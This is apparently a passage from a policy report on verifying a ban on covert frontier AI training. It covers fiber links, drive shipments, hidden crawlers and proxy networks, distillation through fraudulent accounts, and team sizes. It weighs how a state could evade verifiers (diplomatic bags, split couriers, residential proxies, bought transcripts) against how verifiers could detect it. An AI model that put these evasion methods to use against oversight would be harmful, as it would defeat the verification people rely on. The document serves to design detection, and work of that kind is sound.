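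Two secret sites sharing a trillion-parameter training run would need 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, or 17 gigabits per second or less with low-communication training. Microsoft's planned capacity is nearly 190 times the first figure and more than 17,000 times the second. A verifier who looked only for networks like Microsoft's would miss a hidden one that needed a single pair of fiber strands.

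Other companies are also building fiber routes for ordinary commercial use. Zayo plans 15,000 new route miles by 2030 (Tomás, 2026, *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies*). More than 8,000 of them come from a partnership with Nvidia that includes six new long-haul routes (Mitchell, 2026, *Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure*). During such a boom, another cable attracts little notice. An agreement that stopped the construction of AI data centers would probably slow the boom and make a new high-capacity route easier to detect. Zayo's network chief says long-haul construction takes "years of planning, permitting and materials" (Telecompaper, *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning*), so a state that wanted to hide a cable among these routes would have to start early.

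### Ordinary links and missing ones

Fiber is so common that a connection alone is almost no evidence of a secret site. Lumen, one of many American carriers, has 340,000 route miles, according to Telecompaper's *Lumen launches new Dual Path service; expands AI Service Assurance*. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network* reports 163,000 customer locations directly on its network. Factories, hospitals, army bases and ordinary data centers all have links, and many lease dark fiber. The address is what matters, as it is for a truckload of servers. Several hundred gigabits per second to a building that its owner describes as a grain store would need explaining.

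A large computing site with no link is much rarer. TeleInfoToday quotes Bill Long, a Zayo executive, as calling data centers without connectivity "just expensive refrigerators". Zayo sells connectivity, but his point holds for commercial sites, because nearly all their customers are elsewhere.

Failing to find a fiber link can be much more informative than finding one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a verifier could find a link at 99 percent of ordinary large data centers but at only 70 percent of covert training sites, because the rest use an air gap. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the site is covert divided by its probability if the site is ordinary. For finding a link, the ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.99, or about 0.7, which makes a covert site slightly less likely. For finding no link, it is 0.30 divided by 0.01, or 30.

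Even a ratio of 30 does not prove much when covert sites are very rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. If there are 1,000 such data centers and one is covert, about ten ordinary ones will seem to have no link, and each site that seems to have none has only about a 3 percent chance of being the covert one. Ten or eleven sites are still few enough to inspect.

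In practice, the verifier would have trouble establishing that a link is missing. An old duct could hold an undeclared cable, and a state carrier could deny knowing of one. At almost no cost, a state could also give the site an ordinary connection for its offices and keep the training machines off it, which would make the site look like any other from outside.

The lack of a high-capacity fiber link also can't help a verifier find an unknown site. Once imagery or power records have pointed to a building, though, it can help test the official explanation, which might be that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States has 137 known mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. A mine needs hardly more bandwidth than an office, so a low-capacity link is consistent with that explanation. If the state has instead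 declared a commercial cloud data center, such a link fits poorly with the declaration. An inspector could then ask which customers the site serves and which carriers bring in their data, and check the answers with both.

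## Moving data and weights by physical shipment

A site without a fast connection can receive its data on drives. Engineers call this sneakernet because somebody walks the data from one machine to another. None of the data is usable until the drives arrive, but shipping a large amount often takes less time than sending it over a network.

### How fast a shipment is

The effective bandwidth of a shipment is the amount of data divided by the total time, including the time to copy the data onto the drives and off again. If the load is D bytes, and the writing, the journey and the reading take W, T and R seconds, the bandwidth in bits per second is

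8 × D / (W + T + R)

Drives holding a petabyte fit in a car. Delivering them in a day is equivalent to transferring data at about 93 gigabits per second (8 × 10^15 bits over 86,400 seconds), which would nearly fill a 100-gigabit link.

Copying the data can take longer than shipping it. In *TeraScale SneakerNet*, Gray, Chong and colleagues (2002) allowed 24 hours for overnight delivery of one terabyte. Writing and reading the data took another 92 hours on tape or 19 on disks, for an effective bandwidth of 18 megabits per second with tape and 52 with disks.

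A single hard drive now takes longer to fill, because capacity has grown faster than speed. The disks that Gray and his colleagues used held 153 gigabytes and averaged 25 megabytes per second, so each took 1.7 hours to fill. A 30-terabyte drive that averages 250 megabytes per second takes 33 hours. A petabyte needs 34 of these drives. Even if the machines at each end copy all 34 at once, writing and reading take 67 hours in total. With a day's travel, the effective bandwidth is about 25 gigabits per second, roughly a quarter of the ideal figure.

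Flash storage is faster. Microsoft rents out a device called Data Box that holds 525 terabytes. It accepts large files at about 7 gigabytes per second, which would fill it in 21 hours, but in practice loading half a petabyte takes just under two days on average. Microsoft ships the device by next-day air in most regions. If unloading also takes two days, the whole transfer takes five days, only one of them in transit, and averages 9.7 gigabits per second. Using more devices would raise that rate, provided that both ends have enough ports and fast enough storage.

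### Trucks, terminals and telescopes

The largest commercial service of this kind was Snowmobile, run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS (2016), it was a 45-foot shipping container, carried by truck, that held up to 100 petabytes and had GPS tracking, constant video surveillance and an optional escort vehicle. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS Snowmobile delivers petabytes to the cloud by truck* gives the loading speed as 1 terabit per second, or about ten days for a full load. If unloading took as long, a three-day drive would be only an eighth of the total time, and the effective bandwidth would be about 400 gigabits per second.

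AWS retired the truck in April 2024, according to the online notes *AWS Snow Family*, and no longer offers its smaller transfer devices to new customers. Customers can instead take their own drives to an upload site. AWS (2026) lists ten metropolitan areas with such sites, including London, Tokyo and Phoenix, and mentions training data for driver-assistance systems as a common use. Each site has at least two 100-gigabit cables, as Data Center Dynamics' *AWS launches Data Transfer Terminals* reports, so uploading a petabyte could take as little as 11 hours. Carrying AI training data on drives is therefore often ordinary business.

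Astronomers also ship data on hard drives. The Event Horizon Telescope, which made the first image of a black hole, is a network of observatories that record the same object at the same time. A fully equipped station records 64 gigabits per second onto 128 hard drives with a total capacity of about a petabyte, according to *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. II. Array and Instrumentation* (2019). In *From Petabytes to a Black Hole*, Blackburn (2019) gives a target of a petabyte a month, about 3 gigabits per second, and calls this infeasible from remote sites without physical transport.

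The astronomer Dan Marrone told a press conference that the observations behind the first image of a black hole filled five petabytes, or more than half a ton of drives. In *Seeing a black hole with half a ton of hard drives*, Snell estimates that 700 terabytes could get from the Hawaiian summit to the processing center in Massachusetts in 14 hours. That is 111 gigabits per second, excluding copying time. Reading the drives at a station's recording speed would take another 24 hours and lower the rate to about 41 gigabits per second.

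The drives from the South Pole took much longer. They recorded their data in April 2017, but no flights leave the station between February and October. The shipment left in early November and reached Massachusetts on December 13, according to *EHT Status Update, December 15 2017* (Doeleman, 2017). A petabyte delivered over those eight months still averages about 380 megabits per second, more than three times what a 100-day pretraining run on text uses. A secret project that can plan ahead could therefore tolerate very slow deliveries.

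### Drives carried to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Huang and Lin reported the trip in the Wall Street Journal that June, in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center because American export controls restrict China's access to those chips. The example site has about 40 times as many servers.

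Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives the load as 4.8 petabytes because it treats 80 terabytes as the capacity of each drive. The Journal's wording suggests that 80 terabytes was the total, and no hard drive on sale at the time held that much. The smaller figure is also consistent with the engineers' view that an internet transfer could take months, since sending 80 terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes 74 days.

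The engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program before they left, because major changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. They later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. On a trip the year before, they had carried all the drives in one piece of luggage. This time they used four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs.

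The drives reached the data center, so customs did not stop them. Huang and Lin learned of the operation from people involved in it. They also cite a corporate registry document for the Malaysian company the developer had set up, which had three local directors and an offshore parent. Malaysia's government then said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The leads in this case came from people and paperwork, but one exposed case can't show how many similar trips went unnoticed.

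### What the example site would ship

The table estimates a year's shipments for an air-gapped site, using 30-terabyte drives and one copy of everything. The sizes of the software collection and the monthly updates are assumptions.

| Shipment | Size | Drives | Trips in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text and saved web pages | 220 terabytes | 8 | 1 |
| A billion images and a million hours of video | 1.2 petabytes | 40 | Same trip |
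| Stored copy of software components | 50 terabytes | 2 | Same trip |
| Updates to data, code and software | Up to 10 terabytes each | 1 each time | 12 |
| Model answers out, human ratings back | Gigabytes | A memory stick | 0 to 52 |
| Weights out | 2 terabytes each | 1 each time | 1 to 5 |

The first delivery is about 1.5 petabytes on 50 drives. At roughly 0.7 kilograms each, the drives weigh 35 kilograms, or 70 with a spare set. Sending the same data over a gigabit link would take more than four months. Ten million hours of video would require more than 300 additional drives, which would still fit in a van.

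The number of trips depends mostly on how the project organizes its work. Monthly updates and one delivery of finished weights take 14 trips. Exchanging material weekly with raters who work elsewhere, and shipping a few early versions of the model, brings the total to 70. If the state runs the model where it trained it and does without updates, it needs only one delivery, before training starts. The engineers would then have to work around every missing software component and every mistake in the data, which is why the Malaysian trip took eight weeks to prepare.

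### Traces of a shipment

Buying the drives leaves almost no usable trace. Nvidia's own H100 server contains ten drives, so a site with 12,500 of these servers would have 125,000. Even a verifier who could see every purchase would not notice another hundred drives.

Customs officers can find drives only if the drives cross a border, which a state can avoid by collecting its data at home. Even at a border, drives are harder to spot than computing equipment. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) says that in October 2026 Malaysia reported intercepting the servers, which had been falsely declared as electric components. A suitcase of hard drives is worth far less and needs no false label, because many travelers carry drives. Sending drives by commercial freight creates paperwork. Gray and colleagues found that import and export taxes on a used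 storage computer worth $1,000 could exceed $500. A government can avoid the paperwork by using a diplomatic bag, which customs officers may not open.

The journeys are also inconspicuous. Staff, food and spare parts arrive at a site of this size all the time, and a storage drive fits in a coat pocket. A satellite analyst would see nothing unusual in one more car at the gate, but an investigator who already knew the driver would find the trip informative, especially if the same person regularly visited an AI laboratory and then a supposed warehouse 300 kilometers away.

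A courier who makes the whole journey knows both addresses, so an investigator who identifies the courier can find the site without intercepting any data. The state could split the route between two couriers so that neither knows both addresses, but they would need a place to meet, and the state would have to trust one more person.

The CIA found Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, by following a courier. Bin Laden lived for about five years in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, with no telephone or internet connection. American officials told reporters after his death that he wrote messages on a computer and saved them to flash drives, which a courier took to distant internet cafés to send. The agency had no phone or internet traffic from the compound to intercept, so it searched for the courier. Detainees had given interrogators the courier's alias in the years after the attacks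 of September 2001. By about 2007 the CIA had his real name, and two years later it knew roughly where in Pakistan he worked. In August 2010 it traced him to the compound, which American forces raided the following May.

Once the CIA had the address, the lack of a telephone line also became evidence. The property was worth about $1 million, yet its owners had no known source of wealth. Even so, American officials' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was inside ranged from about 40 to 95 percent.

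The search took most of a decade, while the example site runs for only a year. Bin Laden's courier worked for him throughout that time, but a training site might need only a dozen trips, or even one. An agency that first hears of a courier after pretraining has begun will probably be too late to stop the run, though it might still find the site or the finished model. Its chances are better if it already watches the people who carry material for a state's AI program. A training site also has a much larger workforce than a family compound, so other people besides the courier would be worth following.

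### Risks to the operator

Drives can get lost, break or become unreadable. Before switching to disks, Gray and colleagues tried to move five terabytes between two data centers on tape. They wrote all the tapes but never managed to read them all. A spare set of drives protects against such failures at little cost, but the project then has twice as many drives to guard.

Commercial transfer devices encrypt data as standard, so a thief without the key can't read a stolen drive, but encryption doesn't protect against a person at either end who has the key. The finished weights are the most tempting target, because at 2 terabytes they fit on one small flash drive. An insider copying at 2 gigabytes per second would need 17 minutes. If the copy reached a verifier, the state would lose exclusive possession of the model it had built the site to produce, and the verifier would gain some of the best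 evidence available. Experts could run the model and estimate from its size and ability how much computing had gone into it.

Someone could also alter the data in transit. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. The sender sends the hash by a separate route, and the receiver recalculates it from the delivered file and checks that the two match. This check can't detect changes made before the sender calculated the hash.

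Malicious software is a greater danger, because it can damage the machines that read the drive. Gray and colleagues warned that a shipped computer might carry viruses, and that an interceptor could modify the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Erasing the disks would not make a computer modified in this way safe.

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, showed that such software can reach a plant with no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives, and it attacked the control systems at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and by outside estimates it destroyed about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. The worm also spread to computers far from Natanz. Each copy kept a log of the machines it had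 passed through, and analysts at the security company Symantec used these logs to trace the early infections to five organizations in Iran.

A foreign agency that got similar software onto a drive bound for a training site could corrupt the run, perhaps subtly enough for the engineers to blame their own code. If the software also copied itself to outgoing drives, it might reveal where it had been. The operator can reduce this risk by checking every file on a separate machine and copying only approved material to clean drives. The extra reading and writing adds nearly three days for full 30-terabyte drives, and the checks need staff who know what to look for. With monthly updates, they would have to repeat the process at least a dozen times a year, and a single missed file could let the software through.

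## Collecting training data without revealing the project

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and whoever collects it for a hidden site leaves an entry in the logs of every website they visit. A state can also get data without visiting the websites, and most of these methods leave even less for a verifier to find.

### What a crawler leaves behind

A web crawler is a program that downloads pages automatically. It starts with a list of addresses, fetches each page and adds any new links it finds to the list. A well-behaved crawler first reads a file called robots.txt, where the site's owner states which pages crawlers should leave alone, but a crawler can ignore this file.

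For each request, a website's server typically logs the time, the page, and the visitor's IP address and user agent, a line of text that identifies the visiting software. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, identifies itself as GPTBot. Any program can give a false user agent, but the IP address is harder to fake because the server sends the page to that address. The log also shows how the visitor behaves. A person opens a page, the browser loads its pictures, and the person reads for a while and perhaps follows a link. A simple crawler requests hundreds of pages at even intervals, in the order it found the links, and often ignores the pictures.

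The operator of a hosting network can see visits to many websites, while a site's owner sees only visits to that site. Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors, is the largest source of published figures. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) puts the share of the web behind Cloudflare's network at more than 20 percent. The company can recognize the same program on thousands of sites, even if the program changes its name and address.

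### A crawl of two billion pages

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that publishes a free archive of web pages about once a month. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, describe a crawl that ran from August 7 to 20 and collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains. Uncompressed, the pages take up 360 tebibytes, or 396 terabytes. Over 14 days, or 1.21 million seconds, this gives

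2.14 × 10^9 / (1.21 × 10^6) ≈ 1,770 pages per second

8 × 3.96 × 10^14 / (1.21 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 gigabits per second

Many servers compress pages before sending them, and the compressed archive is 93 terabytes, so the actual download rate could have been as low as 0.6 gigabits per second. Either way, a single commercial fiber connection would be enough. The October archive, the latest that Common Crawl lists, is about the same size, with 2.16 billion pages.

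The average domain supplied 65 pages in two weeks, or about one every five hours. Large sites supplied far more, but the owner of a small site would probably never notice the downloads.

Cloudflare would see much more of such a crawl, mixed with a great deal of other traffic. In March 2025, AI crawlers sent Cloudflare more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1 percent of all requests it received. Common Crawl's August crawl averaged 153 million pages a day. If a fifth of those pages were on sites behind Cloudflare, the company would have seen about 31 million requests a day, equal to about 0.06 percent of the AI crawler traffic in March.

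Automated traffic has grown since then. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) attributes 35 percent of web requests in the third quarter of 2026 to bots, up from 30 percent a year earlier. Weiss and colleagues put the share at more than half. Small crawlers have also multiplied, so an unfamiliar one is not unusual. Crawlers outside the nine largest sent 12 percent of AI crawler requests in that quarter, up from 4 percent a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

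A verifier might instead watch the declared crawlers, in case a company's crawling drops when its staff move to a secret project. But crawler traffic also varies widely for commercial reasons. Bytespider, the crawler of the Chinese company ByteDance, went from 3 percent of AI crawler requests to 8 percent and back to 4 percent within about a year. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* shows an earlier sharp fall for Bytespider in the year to July 2025.

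### Tracing a crawler that hides its identity

The best-documented case of hidden crawling involves Perplexity, a company whose AI answers questions from web pages. Website owners complained to Cloudflare that Perplexity still used their content after they had blocked its crawlers. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes the investigation. Cloudflare's engineers bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity declares. Then they asked Perplexity about the sites, and it described their content in detail.

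In the logs, a second program fetched pages when the declared crawlers could not. It posed as Chrome on a Mac, used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. Cloudflare fingerprinted the program using machine learning and network signals, and found that it sent 3 to 6 million requests a day to tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day from Perplexity's declared crawlers. When the engineers gave ChatGPT the same test, it read robots.txt and stopped.

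Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity uses only occasionally, according to The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*. The test is good evidence that Perplexity got pages its declared crawlers could not reach, because its answers contained details from unlisted sites. It is weaker evidence about who sent the 3 to 6 million requests, because a fingerprint identifies a piece of software that many customers can rent.

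The case suggests that Cloudflare could notice a state's hidden crawler. A crawl as large and fast as Common Crawl's, which covered 2.14 billion pages, would send Cloudflare five to ten times as many requests as the program it linked to Perplexity. To avoid attention, a state could spread the crawl over a year, which would send Cloudflare only about 1.2 million requests a day.

Finding out who runs the crawler would be much harder. Cloudflare started with complaints about a named company and could query that company's public product. A secret project has no public product, so investigators might get only a fingerprint and a list of IP addresses.

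A verifier could plant unique sentences on decoy pages that only misbehaving bots see, such as the AI-written ones Cloudflare already offers its customers. If a model later reproduced those sentences, its training data almost certainly included the crawl that collected them. But the verifier would need access to the model, which the state may never release. Developers also filter out low-quality pages, and a model often fails to memorize a sentence it has seen only once.

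### Proxy networks

A crawler's IP address normally shows at least roughly where it runs. A residential proxy network hides that location by relaying a customer's traffic through devices in other people's homes, so the traffic appears to come from ordinary households.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes how Google, the FBI and others acted against one such network, NetNut, in July 2026. Google estimates that NetNut controlled at least 2 million devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes whose owners were unaware of it. If a state sent a crawl like Common Crawl's through 2 million devices, each would fetch only 77 pages a day, or about 14 megabytes, so neither the household nor the website would have much reason to notice.

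Google can still sometimes tell who is behind a proxy. In one week of June 2026, it saw 316 distinct threat groups using suspected NetNut devices. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in a week of January, Google saw more than 550 groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, using another network, IPIDEA. Google recognizes these groups because it already tracks their attacks, so it would have no such history for a new crawler that only reads public pages.

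Shutting down one network has only a temporary effect. After Google's action against IPIDEA in January, proxy operators that had lost devices bought capacity from their competitors. Because of such reselling, several companies may handle one customer's traffic. A state that uses these networks therefore relies on the discretion of businesses it doesn't control, and an investigator who obtained their records might be able to trace the customer.

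### Public, purchased and domestic data

A state can avoid all this by downloading pages that others have already crawled, such as Common Crawl's archives, which anyone can fetch over an ordinary web connection. The compressed August archive takes 21 hours to download at 10 gigabits per second, and a text-only version takes 14 hours at 1 gigabit per second. The ten archives for January to October 2026 contain about 21 billion page captures, though many pages appear more than once.

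The companies that host the archives can log who downloads them, but the list would be long. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the users, and thousands of research papers cite the archive. A download is therefore almost no evidence of a secret project. The main drawback for the state is the quality of the data. Common Crawl cuts off files at 5 mebibytes, so some long documents are incomplete, and the state's engineers would have to remove a lot of duplicates and junk.

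Buying data leaves a better trace, because the seller has a contract, a customer and a delivery address. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, most of them individually negotiated. A verifier could look for a buyer with no obvious use for the data, such as a small trading firm that licenses decades of engineering journals. But a state can buy through a national library or a university, which has an obvious reason to license journals, so verifiers may learn more from payment records than from the contract.

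Collecting data domestically may leave no trace abroad. A government can order a search engine to hand over its copies of the pages it indexes. Ministries, broadcasters, phone companies and national archives hold material that no foreign crawler can reach. The people who find and copy the data will know about the request, but they don't have to be told its purpose. Such collections are strongest in the country's own language, and censors may already have removed some of the content.

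### Synthetic data

The project can also generate data with a model it already has or one that anyone can download. Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10^23 operations to produce a trillion tokens. The example site can do that many operations in about 50 minutes of training. Generating text uses the chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the training efficiency, the job would take about eight hours.

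Nobody outside the site sees the engineers use an older model to generate training data. But the new model may learn the old one's mistakes, so the engineers need some way to pick out good answers. In programming and mathematics, software can do much of this by running tests or checking proofs. Good answers are harder to pick out in history or diplomacy, and a stronger model's answers are more valuable there.

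### Distillation through foreign accounts

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller ones. A secret project might want to distill a foreign company's best model, which would require sending that company many questions.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Larger cases followed. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a June accusation against Alibaba, and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the September figures for Alibaba.

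| Company | Period or disclosure | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

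The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals may count some exchanges twice. In September, Anthropic reported five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

Anthropic gives unusually specific reasons for its February attributions. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

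Anthropic is both the accuser and the injured party, but the NSA, CISA and FBI also accuse six companies of distilling American models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and think the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. The agencies advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. They also advise AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, because the distillers spread their requests among all three.

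Distillation is easier to attribute than crawling because an AI company has the customer's account, payment records and the full text of every question, while a website shows the same public page to everyone. The questions can also show what skills the customer wants its own model to learn. A secret project that asked a foreign model thousands of questions about training on 100,000 chips would reveal a lot about its plans.

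A careful state would make fewer mistakes than these companies. It could keep its researchers' names out of the requests, and it would have no published product plans to compare with them. Commercial resellers already mix distillation requests with those of other customers, and one such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A state might not need accounts at all. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some developers bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, which requires no contact with Anthropic.

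The amount of data is small. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 terabytes. That is 1 percent of a 30-trillion-token pretraining set, so distilled data is mainly useful for post-training. The data would also fit on one drive, so the accounts, the people who run them and the training site can be in three different countries.

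### What a state with an AI industry still has to collect

If a verifier traces a large hidden crawl or distillation campaign to a state with an active AI industry, the finding is weak evidence of a secret project. That state's companies probably crawl and distill anyway, so the verifier would be about as likely to see this activity without a secret project as with one. The same finding would be more suspicious in a state with no AI companies, though a search engine or an intelligence service could also explain it.

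The finding would not show where the training site is, or whether there is one. Crawled pages can sit in storage for years before anyone trains on them. An agreement that banned large training runs should leave fewer innocent explanations for crawling, since Weiss and colleagues attribute 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026 to AI training. But more than a third of requests come from crawlers that serve several purposes, including search, and these crawlers could lawfully keep operating.

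A state with declared AI companies has little reason to run a secret crawl, because it can copy the data those companies already have. This includes pretraining data that their engineers have cleaned and tested, saved web pages, practice tasks, human ratings and perhaps millions of answers from foreign models. The example site's first delivery would fit on about 50 drives, and copying a finished collection saves the secret project months of work.

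Some material would be missing or would go out of date. The project might want recent news and new versions of software, which it can get from public archives and ordinary downloads. It might also want specialist data for whatever the state wants the model to do. If that purpose is military, the government probably already has the data. Answers from the newest foreign models are the main thing the state can't get at home. They would help the project keep up, but it could do without them.

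A verifier would learn more about such a state by tracking how training data is copied than by tracking how it is collected. An agreement could require declared companies to log every full copy of their training data and let inspectors see the log, but a government that controls a company could order it to leave a copy out. The engineers who made the copy would still know about it, though they might not find it unusual, because companies also copy whole data sets for backups and when they move to a new data center.

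## How many researchers and engineers a secret project needs

A copied data set is useful only to people who know how to train a large model on it. Few people do, and some of them are well known in their field, so a verifier might notice if they went missing. The chance of noticing depends on how many people the project needs and how much of their work AI can do instead.

### The work and the experience it takes

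Data engineers remove duplicates and junk from the training set and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. Most of this is common programming work. Model designers choose the network's size and structure and test ideas in small experiments, which need little equipment. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and few people have seen that happen often enough to predict it.

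Distributed-systems engineers make thousands of chips work as one machine. They divide the model among the chips, keep the network from slowing them down and restart the run after failures. This experience is probably the rarest, because people can only get it on a very large cluster, and it goes out of date. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the system it had used for GPT-4. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same conversation, lists the number and variety of hardware and software failures among the major difficulties. A team that had only read about runs on 100,000 chips would meet many of these problems for the first time.

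Post-training specialists build practice tasks, write the software that scores them and run the reinforcement learning. More organizations have this experience because a useful experiment needs fewer chips. Evaluators test the results, which requires care but few rare skills. An air-gapped site also needs its own engineers for storage, logins and monitoring, and the project needs a few managers.

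Very few people could lead such a project. David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model.

### Published counts

Developers often name the people who worked on a model, and Baker and colleagues counted those names for GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first Gemini. The other figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also cites Luan's estimate.

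| Model | Developer | Year | People listed | Core contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 287 | 85 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 1,254 | 712 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 529 | 222 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google DeepMind | 2024 | 1,135 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 199 | – |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 177 | – |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 168 | – |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 470 | – |

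Companies define "contributor" differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable. The draft treaty gives a different count for Llama 3, 559, perhaps because Baker and colleagues left out external collaborators. The lists also omit many people who would know about a secret project. GPT-4's list excludes the Microsoft staff who helped design and manage its infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues think the lists generally leave out construction and maintenance workers, suppliers' employees and product staff.

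The lists can also overstate the need. A person named may have worked on the model for a year or only a week, and a company that sells its model to the public must do some work that a secret project can skip.

The Chinese teams are the most useful comparison. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, and Moonshot listed less than a seventh as many people for it as Google did for the first Gemini. But Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which the example site could do in twelve hours. The site could manage a run hundreds of times larger, and a team the size of Moonshot's might struggle with that.

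### A range for the example site

Repeating a training run takes far fewer people than doing it the first time. In a conversation in April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked how small a team could train GPT-4 again. Alex Paino, who led the pretraining work on GPT-4.5, thought five to ten people would probably be enough, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. The same article reports Altman as saying that the original GPT-4 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, but Deciphr quotes him as saying this about GPT-4.5, then the company's newest and largest model.

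Paino's ten people would have OpenAI's software, data and cluster, and colleagues nearby. A secret team would have to bring or build most of that. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* quotes a much larger figure from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast in 2024 that "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure location for an American government project. He had in mind a project that led the world, so a state that mostly copies known methods should need fewer people.

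The table gives rough estimates for such a state. The totals in the middle column range from somewhat fewer people than GPT-4's core team to about as many as DeepSeek-V3's full list.

| Role | People, with 2025 methods | People, with heavy use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 5–30 | 2–8 |
| Model design | 3–15 | 2–5 |
| Distributed systems | 8–30 | 5–12 |
| Post-training | 15–60 | 3–15 |
| Evaluation | 5–20 | 2–5 |
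| Storage, logins and monitoring | 10–35 | 4–11 |
| Management | 4–10 | 2–4 |
| Total | 50–200 | 20–60 |

Technicians, builders and guards are extra.

### How far AI reduces the headcount

As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Scher wrote in June that people still mattered, but he expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. A secret project can get the same help by running a model behind the air gap.

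AI agents would use little of the site's computing power. A thousand agents, each writing 100 tokens a second using a model with 100 billion active weights, would need about 2 × 10^16 operations per second, or 0.03 percent of what the site does in training. Even at a tenth of the training efficiency, about 300 of the site's 100,000 chips would be enough. The agents would need more chips to read code and logs, but the site could spare several thousand if it had to.

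AI should replace the most people in writing data filters, practice tasks, scoring software and tests, because a program can check much of the output. It saves fewer people in distributed systems, where somebody has to be responsible for the run at all hours. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. An AI system can watch the logs and suggest a fix, but the officials in charge will probably want a person who understands the run to approve the fix, because a wrong decision could waste weeks on a site that costs more than $5 billion.

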